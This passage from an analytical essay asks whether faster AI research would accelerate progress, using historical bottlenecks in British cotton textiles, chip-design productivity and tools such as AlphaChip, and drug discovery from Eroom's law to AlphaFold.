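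The objection weakens forecasts of a hundredfold acceleration more than forecasts of a modest one. If automation is gradual, the first few doublings stay closer to past experience, and people could check whether each took less time than the last. A sudden switch from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions would immediately go beyond the range of the historical data.

Physical limits must also bring r below one eventually. Forethought sees no reason to expect those limits just above human ability. It points out that humans were only the first species intelligent enough to do science, and that training such an AI would probably use far more computation than a person's brain does between birth and adulthood. Both points suggest there is room for improvement, but they don't show how much research each further doubling would take.

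## How bottlenecks moved in cotton textiles

To turn raw cotton into finished cloth, workers clean it, card it (comb out the fibres), spin it into yarn, weave the yarn and bleach the cloth. Any of these steps can become the bottleneck. The British cotton industry between 1733 and the 1830s is the standard example of inventors removing one bottleneck and creating the next.

In the usual story, John Kay began the sequence in 1733 by patenting the flying shuttle. Until then, weavers had thrown the shuttle by hand to carry the weft (the crosswise thread) through the warp (the lengthwise threads). With Kay's device, they pulled a cord that knocked the shuttle along a track, which supposedly doubled a weaver's output. Spinners still made one thread at a time, so yarn ran short. The journalist Edward Baines wrote in 1835, in a passage reprinted as *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*,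 that the one-thread wheel turned "from morning till night in thousands of cottages" without keeping up with either the weavers or the merchants.

The spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s then made yarn plentiful and weavers scarce. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but power looms took decades to become practical. Meanwhile, the industry needed more raw cotton and a faster way to bleach its cloth.

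### What the spinning machines saved

Hargreaves's jenny stretched and twisted a length of yarn on every spindle at once, then stopped to wind it up. Its yarn was soft and suited only the weft. Richard Arkwright's water frame, from the late 1760s, spun continuously and made yarn strong enough for the warp, which Lancashire weavers had previously made from linen. The textile historian John Styles dates the first all-cotton British calico woven from Arkwright's yarn to about 1773. Samuel Crompton's mule, from about 1779, could spin both kinds of yarn and much finer thread.

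The best-known estimates of the time saved come from Harold Catling, who estimated that spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took 50,000 hours. He put the time for Crompton's first mule at less than 2,400 hours, and for the power-assisted mule of 1825 at little more than 100 hours. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) points out that these figures are for a very fine yarn that nobody in Britain spun before the mule, so Catling had to base the hand-spinning figure on Indian spinners.

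Maw and colleagues made their own estimates for yarns that British workers did spin. The table converts their daily figures, at 12 hours a day, into the hours one worker needed to spin 1,600 hanks of 840 yards each. That is the length of yarn in 100 pounds of the coarse thread common in Lancashire before the machines.

| Method | Hours of work | Output per worker compared with hand spinning |
|---|---|---|
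| Hand wheel, 1760s | 2,400 | 1 |
| Jenny, 1770s | 750 | 3.2 times |
| Hand-powered mule, 1770s | 480 | 5 times |
| Water frame, 1770s | 375 | 6.4 times |
| Hand-powered mule, 1790s | 136 | 17.6 times |
| Power-assisted mule, early 1830s | 23 | 103.5 times |

The first spinning machines raised output less than their number of spindles suggests. A spindle on a hand wheel produced about eight hanks a day, but a spindle on any of the new machines produced fewer than two, partly because the operator had to keep stopping to mend broken threads. Most of the hundredfold gain came from later improvements. Between the 1790s and the early 1830s, output per worker on the mule rose almost sixfold, because the average machine had 76% more spindles, each worker looked after 39% more machines and each spindle produced 140% more yarn.

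Carding held back the early gains too. One woman could card enough cotton for three hand spinners, but a jenny used cotton three times as fast, so each jenny spinner may have needed a full-time carder. Two people then made as much yarn as four had before. The jenny tripled each spinner's output but only doubled output per worker when carders are counted, as Amdahl's law predicts when three-quarters of the work becomes three times faster. Powered carding machines later removed much of this limit.

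### Cloth output and national income

Britain imported about 4 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the mid-1760s and, as Maw and colleagues report, about 600 million in 1850. Judging by the weight of cotton, which is a rough guide, cloth output grew about 150-fold, well below the several-hundredfold saving in Catling's figures. Part of that growth came from employing more people. When Maw and colleagues included the workers who prepared the cotton, they found that yarn output per worker rose from 94 pounds a year with hand spinning to 2,919 pounds in 1850, or about 31-fold.

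By the 1790s a worker on the new machines produced 9 to 18 times as much yarn as a hand spinner had, but the effect on the whole economy was far smaller. The economic historian Richard Sullivan wrote in *Patent Counts and Textile Invention* (1995) that the best estimates showed no significant change in British output per person during the eighteenth century. *Theories of Technological Progress and the British Textile Industry*, by O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt, summarises research that found little effect from new industrial technology outside textiles and basic metalworking until the second quarter of the nineteenth century.

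Weak-link models would predict this if cotton spinning was only a small part of the country's work. Cheaper yarn creates new demand for cloth, but somebody then has to grow the cotton, weave the yarn and sell the cloth.

### Weavers, raw cotton and bleaching

Cartwright's loom did not end the shortage of weavers. Warp threads broke under the strain, and the operator had to keep stopping the loom to dress them with paste. Other inventors worked on these problems for decades. According to O'Brien and colleagues, an effective solution came only about five decades after the spinning machines, from the engineer Richard Roberts. Britain had perhaps 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 80,000 in the early 1830s.

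Mill owners meanwhile sold their yarn to a growing number of hand-loom weavers. Plain cotton weaving was easy to learn, and good pay in the late eighteenth century attracted so many people that pay was falling within a few years of 1800. Pay should have held up if weavers were still scarce, so the new weavers had largely ended the shortage about two decades before Roberts built his loom in 1822.

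Raw cotton became a constraint because the machines used so much of it. The short-fibred cotton that grew well across the American South had sticky seeds, which took a worker most of a day to pick out of one pound. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 pulled the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds. The gin made the crop worth growing, but the extra cotton came from new land and the forced labour of a rapidly growing number of enslaved people. Within about a decade the United States was Britain's main supplier.

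Cotton ran short again when the American Civil War cut off Southern supplies in the early 1860s. Manufacturers turned to Indian and Egyptian cotton and looked for ways to waste less. The war raised the price of cotton, but the changes it prompted also saved labour and machinery.

Bleaching once took six to eight months, as workers repeatedly soaked cloth and laid it out in fields. The French chemist Claude Berthollet showed in the 1780s that chlorine could whiten cloth, and the Scottish manufacturer Charles Tennant patented a convenient bleaching powder in 1799. By the 1830s bleaching took hours. An idea from chemistry had removed the limit. Without it, bleaching more cloth would have required more fields and more money tied up in unfinished cloth, as well as more workers.

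### Imbalances and reverse salients

Nathan Rosenberg's *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969) proposed an explanation for why inventors worked on one problem before another. The desire for profit does not explain the order, because a firm gains from cutting any of its costs. But when one of two connected processes speeds up, the slower one keeps the firm from getting the full benefit, and the people running the factory can see where the difficulty lies. Rosenberg called the resulting chains of invention "compulsive sequences" and cited cotton as the example economic historians already knew.

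Machine tools are a clearer case. In 1900 the engineer Frederick Taylor and his associates demonstrated a new steel that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with 18 to 22 before. Existing lathes could not withstand the stress, so manufacturers redesigned their frames, drives and controls. They also went beyond what the new steel required by adding gears that let operators change speed by moving a lever. Rosenberg observed that the size of a discovery need not match the size of the problem that prompted it.

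Strikes could also focus inventors' attention. In 1825 Manchester manufacturers facing a strike by skilled mule spinners appealed to Roberts, who invented a mule that did much of the spinners' work automatically. Rosenberg thought fear of such disruption led inventors to try to replace skilled workers, regardless of their wages. Allen, by contrast, attributed the jenny to high wages.

Rosenberg also argued that industrial countries solve only a small fraction of the problems they are capable of solving. If he was right, progress was often limited because capable people were working on something else. In that case, knowing which problem to work on would help more than thinking faster. Someone able to solve the problem must also learn of it. Rosenberg suggested that imbalances had prompted fewer inventions in farming because farmers lacked the training to solve the technical problems they saw,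 and had to wait for agricultural colleges and specialists.

The historian Thomas Hughes developed a related idea, the reverse salient, in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electrification. The term originally meant a section of an advancing military front that has fallen behind the rest. Hughes used it for any part of a technological system that holds back the system's growth. Thomas Edison's early electricity network, for example, used low-voltage direct current, which needed so much copper wire that power stations could serve only customers within about a mile. Edison's engineers reduced the copper needed with a three-wire circuit, but the range remained short. A rival system solved the problem with alternating current, using transformers to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for customers.

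Rosenberg's imbalance is between connected operations, such as spinning and weaving, and can arise even when separate firms own them and nobody manages the whole. Hughes's reverse salient is a lagging part of a system, but which part counts as lagging depends on what the builders want the system to do, so they have to identify it and turn it into a problem that engineers can solve. It may be a machine, a law or a shortage of finance. Hughes also emphasised that people may replace the existing system if they can't solve a problem within it.

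Rosenberg's version fits the early cotton industry better, because spinners and weavers worked in thousands of homes. Hughes's version fits Arkwright's mills, where one owner had to match carding machines, water power, spinning frames and workers to each other.

### Doubts about challenge and response

The inventions followed a less neat pattern of challenge and response than their order suggests. Most Lancashire cottons were narrow enough for a weaver to pass the shuttle through easily by hand, and few of the county's cotton weavers used Kay's flying shuttle before Hargreaves built the jenny. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the flying shuttle's effects were too limited to explain the wave of spinning inventions. Lewis Paul had also patented a roller-spinning machine in 1738, only five years after Kay's patent and well before the flying shuttle could have caused a general shortage of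 cotton yarn.

Yarn may still have been scarce for other reasons. From the late 1740s manufacturers found new customers at home, in North America and in West Africa, just as raw cotton became more expensive. Makers of checked and striped cloth could replace some of the cotton with cheaper linen. Makers of cloth for printing could not, because linen took dye less well and changing the usual half-and-half mixture spoiled the pattern. They therefore had a strong reason to want cheaper cotton spinning, and faster weaving had little to do with it.

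O'Brien and colleagues add that recorded textile inventions did not cluster around whichever step was supposedly the bottleneck at the time. An imbalance doesn't explain Kay's invention either, since no glut of yarn preceded it. They also cite the long delays as an objection, much as Mowery and Rosenberg objected to explaining the timing of inventions by demand.

Rosenberg's account fits later improvements better. From about the 1790s, according to O'Brien and colleagues, most textile inventors worked in the industry and tried to solve precisely defined problems with existing machines. Earlier inventors, such as Cartwright, more often came from outside the industry. *Inventive Activity in the British Textile Industry, 1700–1800* (Griffiths, Hunt and O'Brien, 1992) also dates a change in the nature of invention, and faster productivity growth, to the 1790s. Later improvements produced most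 of the gain in spinning, so Rosenberg's account would explain much of that gain even if it applied only to them.

Rosenberg acknowledged that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. A stronger test would be to list the imbalances that people complained about at the time, including those that nobody solved, and check whether inventors paid more attention to the steps involved than to others.

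### How long each shortage lasted

The length of a shortage is easier to measure than the motives of inventors. A shortage begins when the scarce step becomes more expensive or holds up the others, and ends when the expense or delay eases. The dates below are approximate, and historians could reasonably move several by a decade.

| Scarce input or step | Period of shortage | What did most to end it |
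|---|---|---|
| Cotton yarn | 1750s to 1780s | New machines, then investment in copies of them |
| Weaving | 1780s to about 1800 | More hand-loom weavers |
| Raw cotton | 1780s to about 1800 | The cotton gin, new land and enslaved labour |
| Fast bleaching | 1780s to about 1800 | Discoveries in chemistry |

These shortages each lasted roughly 15 to 30 years. Human insight was essential in three of the four cases, but it was not enough to end any of the shortages by itself. Yarn, for example, became plentiful only after manufacturers had paid for huge numbers of machines. Patrick Colquhoun, a merchant at the time, estimated that Britain had 1.9 million machine spindles in 1787, about two decades after the jenny's invention.

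Turning an idea into a useful machine often took longer than the shortage lasted. Paul patented roller spinning about three decades before Arkwright made it profitable, and nearly four decades passed between Cartwright's power loom patent and Roberts's practical loom. Inventors spent part of that time thinking, but they also had to build prototypes, find money and wait for metalworkers who could make accurate parts. Nobody has worked out how much of the delay each of these caused. If thinking took a quarter of the time between Cartwright's patent and Roberts's loom, instant thought would have brought the practical power loom forward by about ten years.

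## Chip design: computers that design computers, and their engineers

Unlike power looms, computers help design the machines that replace them. This makes chip design the closest past case to a technology that builds its own successor. Engineers use existing computers to run the software that lays out and checks new chips. Faster chips let the software handle larger designs, some of which become the chips that run its next version.

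### From hand-drawn layouts to ready-made blocks

Designing a chip involves four main steps. Engineers first write a specification of what the chip must do, how fast and with how much power. They then work out the logic, a network of simple switching circuits called gates, each with about four transistors. During layout, they give every gate and wire a position on the silicon. During verification, they check that the design meets the specification before the factory makes masks, the expensive stencils for printing the circuits.

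Software took over much of the layout first. In 1971 people still drew the 2,300 transistors of Intel's 4004 processor by hand, but over the next decade or so engineers wrote programs that could place gates and route the wires between them. With logic synthesis, which followed in the late 1980s, an engineer could describe in code how data should move on each clock cycle, and software would work out the gates. In the 1990s companies increasingly bought ready-made blocks, such as processors, and combined them. Computers also ran the tests that checked designs, but people still had to decide what to test and what counted as a correct result.

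By the mid-1990s nobody could have drawn a leading chip by hand. In *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), Charles Seitz showed a one-page plot of a chip area a quarter of a millimetre across and calculated that the whole chip would fill 6,400 such pages.

The chip industry's joint forecast, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), includes estimates by the research firm Gartner Dataquest of how much each advance helped.

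| Year | Advance | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Logic synthesis from a written description (starting point) | 4,000 |
| 1993 | In-house placement and routing | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "Tall thin" engineers, who follow a design through several steps | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from logic to layout | 91,000 |

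Output per designer rose almost 23-fold in 11 years. The two kinds of reuse contributed a factor of about 6.2, and everything else together about 3.7. The largest gain therefore came from letting many teams use work that one team had already done, which reduced the amount of thinking needed but didn't make anyone think faster. One of the other advances, the tall thin engineer, was a change in people's jobs rather than a tool.

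### The design productivity gap

In the late 1990s, many people in the industry feared that factories would soon print more transistors than engineers could use. In the best-known version of this "design productivity gap", transistors per chip grow by 58% a year, doubling every 18 months, while the number that one engineer can design grows by 21%. After ten years, a chip has 97 times as many transistors and each engineer can design 6.7 times as many. Filling the chip then takes 14 times as many engineers, or 14 times as long. In *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era* (2001), Kahng concluded that designing a transistor would become exponentially more expensive relative to making one.

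The size of the gap depends heavily on the growth rates, which differ between accounts of the warning. William Spencer, of the American chip makers' consortium SEMATECH, gave 60% and 20%. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, cites a 1997 SEMATECH warning with rates of 40% and 20%.

| Growth in transistors per chip | Growth in output per engineer | Increase in transistors over ten years | Increase in engineers needed |
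|---|---|---|---|
| 60% a year | 20% a year | 110-fold | 18-fold |
| 58% a year | 21% a year | 97-fold | 14-fold |
| 40% a year | 20% a year | 29-fold | 4.7-fold |

The last row is closest to the actual growth in transistor counts, which Jones says doubled about every two years. Engineers' productivity may also have grown faster than 21% a year. Gartner Dataquest's estimates imply that it grew 33% a year between 1990 and 2001. At that rate, with transistors doubling every two years, a project would have needed only about twice as many designers after 11 years.

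Foster argued that the industry never experienced the gap. Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* attributes this to better design software and the market for ready-made blocks. Hamid's *Design Reuse without Verification Reuse Is Useless* (2012) says such blocks could make up more than 90% of a chip's gates. Designing only a tenth of the gates from scratch would by itself cover most of a 14-fold gap, though engineers would still have to connect and check the rest.

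The ITRS also estimated how much the tools had saved. A handheld organiser chip with 3 million logic gates cost about $15 million to design in 2001, and would have cost $342 million without the advances since 1993. The design takes 33 designer-years at 91,000 gates per designer per year, compared with 750 at 4,000 gates. Each designer-year costs about $460,000, including salary, overheads and software.

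Companies would have made a simpler chip rather than pay the larger sum, as the ITRS acknowledges, so $342 million overstates what the tools saved. The productivity figures are also uncertain. A Japanese working group put output per designer in 1999 at more than six times Gartner Dataquest's estimate. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reported complaints that the roadmap's well-known chart of design costs used data from one company and one design.

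### Where the work went

As software took over more of the logic and layout, checking the design became a larger part of the engineers' job. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a circuit can be in. Ten bits give 1,024 states and twenty give more than a million, so engineers can test only a tiny fraction of what a modern chip might do. Foster calculated, for the sake of argument, that ten times as many transistors could in theory require 1,024 times as much verification. Companies could not afford to hire nearly enough engineers for that, so they had to choose which behaviour to test.

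Verification teams still grew quickly. According to the ITRS, verification engineers outnumbered designers two to one on microprocessor projects by 2001. Foster (2016) found a similar shift on projects using FPGAs, chips that customers configure after manufacture. Between 2012 and 2014, the peak number of designers on these projects grew by 4.9% a year and the peak number of verification engineers by 20.9%.

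The latest industry survey, the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) by Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, reports that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. It covers 604 people, of whom 320 worked on conventional chips and the rest on FPGAs. By Amdahl's law, if the steps followed one another, doing everything except verification instantly would only about double the speed of a project.

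Only 5% of the participants working on conventional chips said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens' announcement of the results. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts the figure in earlier surveys at 30% to 33%. But Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, and its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) cautions against comparing exact figures from before and after that change. The fall since 2024 is better evidence of a real decline, though Siemens does not claim to know the cause.

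More failures may now come from gaps in the specification. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which every block passes its tests, but the finished product fails because of how the hardware, software and power controls interact. Sometimes nobody wrote down how those parts were supposed to work together, and a faster simulator cannot find violations of an unstated rule. Specifying these interactions resembles the work between tasks that Narayanan thinks AI will leave to people.

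Some of the work also moved from hardware to software. Programmers could add features that chip designers would once have had to build into the chip. The ITRS put software at 80% of the cost of developing embedded systems (computers built into other products) in 2001.

### Were engineers or factories the limit?

The case that engineers are the bottleneck is strongest for individual products. According to the 2001 ITRS, manufacturing took weeks, while design and verification took months or years. Preparing to manufacture a chip cost about $1 million, while designing one often cost tens of millions. Kahng also cites a Japanese projection that memory would fill 94% of a chip by 2014 if productivity grew no faster and design effort stayed the same. Memory repeats one small circuit millions of times, so engineers can use it to fill a chip when they don't have time to design anything more complicated.

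The ITRS called design cost the greatest threat to the industry's progress, and its 2007 edition still did, although the industry had kept going. The claim came from the roadmap's design group, whose members had reason to want more spending on design tools. Companies spent far more on manufacturing technology. They may have underinvested in design, as the group believed, or they may have judged that better factories would bring a larger return.

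The case for factories is stronger for the pace of Moore's law. The economist Kenneth Flamm calls photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, the "pacing technology". From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new generation of photolithography and related equipment arrived roughly every three years. Factories also became much more expensive. Spencer said that Intel's first factory cost less than $5 million in 1970, and he expected a new one to cost about $2 billion in 2000.

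According to the ITRS, a typical new chip design took 12 months in 2001. If engineers could have designed chips instantly, each product could have appeared about a year earlier, but they would still have had to wait for the next generation of manufacturing equipment to use smaller transistors. This would have been a one-time gain, unless better chips also helped to develop that equipment faster.

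But people design factories and lithography machines too. Spencer estimated that developing one generation of lithography would cost nearly $350 million between 1995 and 2001, and some of that money paid for researchers. So although manufacturing set the pace, we can't tell from that alone whether manufacturing was itself limited by thinking, experiments or construction.

If human minds were the limit, engineers' share of design budgets should have grown as their tools improved. In the ITRS cost model, salaries and overheads rise only from 65% of the budget in 1990 to 67% in 2001, and software makes up the rest. The model assumes that both costs grow at steady rates, so it is a weak test. Human programmers also write the design software, so its cost would not have fallen as the cost of computing power did.

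Faster computers could do little to shorten another delay in the loop. Kahng wrote that new design methods took as long as five to seven years to go from publication to everyday use, while a new generation of manufacturing equipment arrived every three years. Engineers therefore often designed new chips with methods that researchers had developed for older ones.

None of these figures settles Yudkowsky's question of how much slower Intel's engineers would have been with ten-year-old computers. The ITRS credits the gains it reports to new methods, but does not separate the effect of those methods from that of the faster computers that ran them.

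### AI in layout and verification

The best-known AI tool for chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2021. It places macros, the large blocks on a chip, such as memories. It learns by trial and error, placing the blocks one at a time and receiving a score for the finished arrangement.

AlphaChip's developers defend the system in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), which lists 57 of its layouts in four Google products. Fifty of those layouts were in three generations of Google's AI chips, so an AI system helped design the hardware that later AI systems run on. The developers also report that *Nature* investigated criticism of the AlphaChip paper it had published, found little to correct and published an addendum in 2024.

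Critics doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, later revised) compares it with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts those that make it worse less and less often. AlphaChip's developers had complained that an earlier test did not first train it on other chips, so the revised paper includes the trained version that Google released in August 2024. Simulated annealing still did better with far less computing power. On a test design with 532 macros, for example, it produced shorter wiring in a fraction of the time.

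Both sides could be right. Google's use of the layouts shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but an older method might have done as well on the same chips. The public tests show that the released system performed worse than simulated annealing on the designs the critics tried, which may differ from Google's own. A direct comparison on Google's production designs would be more informative, but outsiders do not have access to them.

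Even a clear win for AlphaChip would be little evidence of how fast the whole loop can run. If placing macros took one month of a two-year project, doing it instantly would shorten the project by about 4%. A better layout might also make the chip faster or more efficient, but that is separate from removing the engineers' share of the work.

Verification offers more room for improvement, since making it twice as fast would shorten a typical project by about a quarter. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond trials, mainly to find the causes of errors and write tests, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into the process. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8% figure does not measure the use of recent language models.

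Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging, but these are their own impressions, and the survey did not compare similar projects with and without AI. They also named lack of trust as one of the main obstacles. An engineer who can't tell why an AI tool has passed a block may have to check it again, losing some of the time the tool saved.

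## Drug discovery: faster laboratory tools, costlier drugs

Chips improved along with chip designers' tools, but the cost of finding each new drug kept rising even as drug researchers' tools improved enormously. In 2012 Jack Scannell, who studies the drug industry, and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall overall.

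*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) repeats the 2012 paper's list of what had improved in the meantime. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure took less than a thousandth of the labour it had 50 years earlier, and testing a collection of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

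According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the FDA approved about 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010, while companies spent more and more on each. Eroom's law therefore describes a fall in drugs approved per dollar of research, not in the number of drugs approved, and anything that raised spending contributed to that fall.

### Four explanations

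Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes in 2012. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new pop song would struggle if everyone could play the Beatles' records for free and never tired of them, and new drugs compete with old ones in much the same way. When a drug's patent expires, other firms sell generic versions that work as well, often at about a tenth of the price. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. A new blood-pressure drug has to beat several good, cheap ones, so companies turn to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat.

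The second cause is the "cautious regulator". After each disaster, such as the birth defects that thalidomide caused around 1960, regulators ask for more evidence of safety and seldom relax the rules later. The third is a tendency to "throw money at it". Companies that had earned good returns from research hired more people and ran more projects, hoping to reach the market first, which raised spending faster than it raised the number of drugs.

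The fourth, the "basic research–brute force" bias, is the most directly relevant to the tools. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass testing of compounds would improve a drug's chances in patients. If they were speeding up a step that did not limit the number of successful drugs, an 800-fold gain in chemistry could have done very little to increase that number.

The 2012 paper was meant to prompt a more systematic analysis, and it did not establish how much each cause contributed to the decline. The first three causes could have produced much of it even if the new tools had worked as well as people hoped.

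### When a better test beats a faster one

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model of the fourth cause. Before researchers try a compound in patients, they test it on proteins, cells or animals that stand in for the disease. A test's predictive validity is how closely its ranking of compounds matches the ranking researchers would get by trying them all in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

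A simplified example shows why this matters so much. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds and takes the one with the highest score into trials. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will typically score about 3.24 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average. Its expected benefit to patients, measured on the same kind of scale, is smaller:

expected benefit = correlation × score of the best compound

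With a correlation of 0.5, the expected benefit is 1.62 standard deviations above average.

| Compounds tested | Typical best score | Expected benefit, correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

Testing ten times as many compounds raises the expected benefit from 1.62 to 1.93. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it slightly more, with no extra testing. The table also shows that results can get worse as tools get faster. A laboratory that moves from 1,000 compounds at a correlation of 0.5 to 10,000 at 0.4 can expect a slightly worse drug.

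Scannell and Bosley calculated the share of chosen compounds that would succeed in patients when very few candidates are good enough, a measure closer to what companies care about. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 again helped more than a tenfold increase in testing. When the correlation was very low, increasing testing by even several orders of magnitude hardly helped. Several mediocre tests in a row were a poor substitute for one good test. When a tenth of the compounds were good enough, finding each good one required testing 14 compounds with a single test that had a correlation of 0.9, but 70 with a series of three tests that had correlations of 0.6.

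They suggest that the average test got worse because good tests fell out of use after leading to effective drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked well in people. When those drugs became cheap generics, companies lost interest in the diseases and stopped using the tests. Research moved to conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and advanced cancers, where the tests are poor and stay in use because nobody has found a drug good enough to end the search.

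The model shows only that this historical hypothesis could be true. Nobody can measure the correlations precisely, because that would mean giving patients many compounds that had failed in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley also think most people in the industry would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice. A company could therefore have made its testing much worse without knowing it, but historians cannot easily check whether any did.

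### Thought, data or biology

The most productive period of drug discovery, from about 1940 to 1970, is evidence that the scarce input was information about patients. Doctors tried relatively few compounds, often with little idea of how they worked, but they tried them directly on sick people. These tests had high predictive validity because they measured nearly the same result the doctors wanted to achieve. Scannell notes that some of this research treated patients as experimental material in ways that would horrify people today. Drug discovery therefore lost one of its best sources of data for ethical reasons, and cheaper chemistry did not replace it.

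How hard the data are to replace depends on the biology of the disease. When a disease comes from a fault in one gene, researchers can put the same fault into a cell or a mouse and have some confidence in the result. But many genes and decades of ageing contribute to most cases of Alzheimer's disease, and researchers do not know which parts of the process a laboratory test has to copy. A good test may be impossible, or nobody may have thought of one yet.

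Human judgement matters too, though its speed may matter less than how companies use it. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often know which tests are poor but choose them because they are cheap, quick or fashionable. They advise trusting that judgement even if it means testing a tenth as many compounds. Companies also have a financial reason to neglect better tests. A patent protects a new molecule, but once an early trial proves that an approach to treating a disease works, rivals can copy the approach without having paid for the test that revealed it. Scannell reports that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, chosen with laboratory tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

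Faster thinking could help most by producing better tests. But checking whether a new test predicts how patients respond requires data from patients, which take as long to collect as the disease takes to run its course.

### Cheap genomes and costly interpretation

DNA sequencing is the most dramatic case of a laboratory tool getting cheaper. *Personalised Medicine* gives an official estimate that a second human genome would have cost up to $50 million with the technology of 2003. That is a fairer starting point than the $2.7 billion cost of the Human Genome Project, which also covered mapping, technology development and much else over 13 years. By 2022, according to *Multi-Omics Profiling for Health*, Ultima Genomics had brought the cost down to $100. That is a fall of up to 500,000-fold in about two decades.

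Elaine Mardis, a geneticist who had helped complete the Human Genome Project, asked in the title of a 2010 commentary whether the $1,000 genome would come with a $100,000 analysis. Any two people differ at millions of places in their DNA. Finding the one or two differences that explain a patient's illness takes specialists in computing, genetics and medicine. Their time was not getting cheaper along with the sequencing machines, an example of Baumol's cost disease within a single medical test.

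*The complete costs of genome sequencing*, a detailed study of one British hospital laboratory, puts the full cost at £6,841 for a cancer case, which needs two samples, and £7,050 for a rare-disease case, which needs three. Chemicals and other consumables used in sequencing made up 68% to 72% of this. Everything else, including equipment, staff and the analysis, came to less than £2,300 a case, far less than $100,000.

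The laboratory processed only 399 samples a year, so it probably paid more for consumables than a large centre would. If consumables became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, a cost split of 70 to 30 would become 7 to 30, and the other work would make up about 81% of the bill. The burden would shift roughly as Mardis expected, although the total would fall by almost two-thirds. The bill also covers only the routine report. When the report lists a genetic variant that nobody understands, explaining it may take years of research, which no hospital includes in the price of the test.

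For drug discovery, interpretation is the larger problem. Cheap genome sequencing can show that a gene is linked to a disease, but researchers still have to find out whether blocking the gene's protein would help patients and whether patients could tolerate it.

### A partial recovery

The long decline stopped around 2010. Scannell reports that annual approvals have roughly doubled since then and that the number of drugs per dollar has risen, though only slightly compared with the hundredfold fall before it. The gain is also smaller than it appears, because companies have moved towards rare diseases and the average new drug has fewer eligible patients. If a company replaces one drug for a million people with two drugs for 10,000 people each, its approvals double while far fewer people benefit.

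In 2016, Scannell and Bosley had already noticed the increase and attributed it to genetics. Sequencing lets doctors identify patients whose cancer or rare disease has the same simple genetic cause, and laboratory tests are much better at predicting what will help these patients. If Scannell and Bosley are right, cheap sequencing eventually led to more drugs, but mainly where it improved predictive validity. The recovery fits their theory better than the idea that drug researchers had run out of easy discoveries. The evidence isn't conclusive, because new drugs for rare diseases also have fewer existing treatments to compete with, so the Beatles problem would predict a recovery there too.

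### What AlphaFold did to laboratory output

AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind presented in late 2020, almost fully automated the laboratory task of determining a protein's three-dimensional structure. It predicts the structure from the protein's genetic sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment that takes months or years and may cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 researchers received hundreds of thousands of predicted structures at once, which allowed economists to study what happens when one slow step in science suddenly becomes almost free.

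Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that structural biologists continued their experiments at almost the same rate and used AlphaFold's predictions to complement them. X-ray measurements are easier to turn into a structure with a similar protein as a template, but unfamiliar proteins had no template before. By the end of the study, AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the new X-ray structures that used a template but had no close relative among earlier experiments.

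Hill and Stein then looked at research that uses protein structures. They compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which AlphaFold added little, with proteins that had none. Basic research on the second group rose by 16% to 25% relative to the first, and the gain reached 35% to 40% by 2024. This suggests that missing structures had held back some research. The increase is still modest for such a large fall in cost, and some of it may be work that scientists would otherwise have done on better-known proteins.

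They found no similar increase in early drug research, which they measured by counting published experiments on whether small molecules bind to a protein. This result is uncertain because the estimates are noisy, the data cover only about three years, and companies keep many such experiments secret. Weak-link models would predict it if protein structures were only one of several things that drug researchers lacked.

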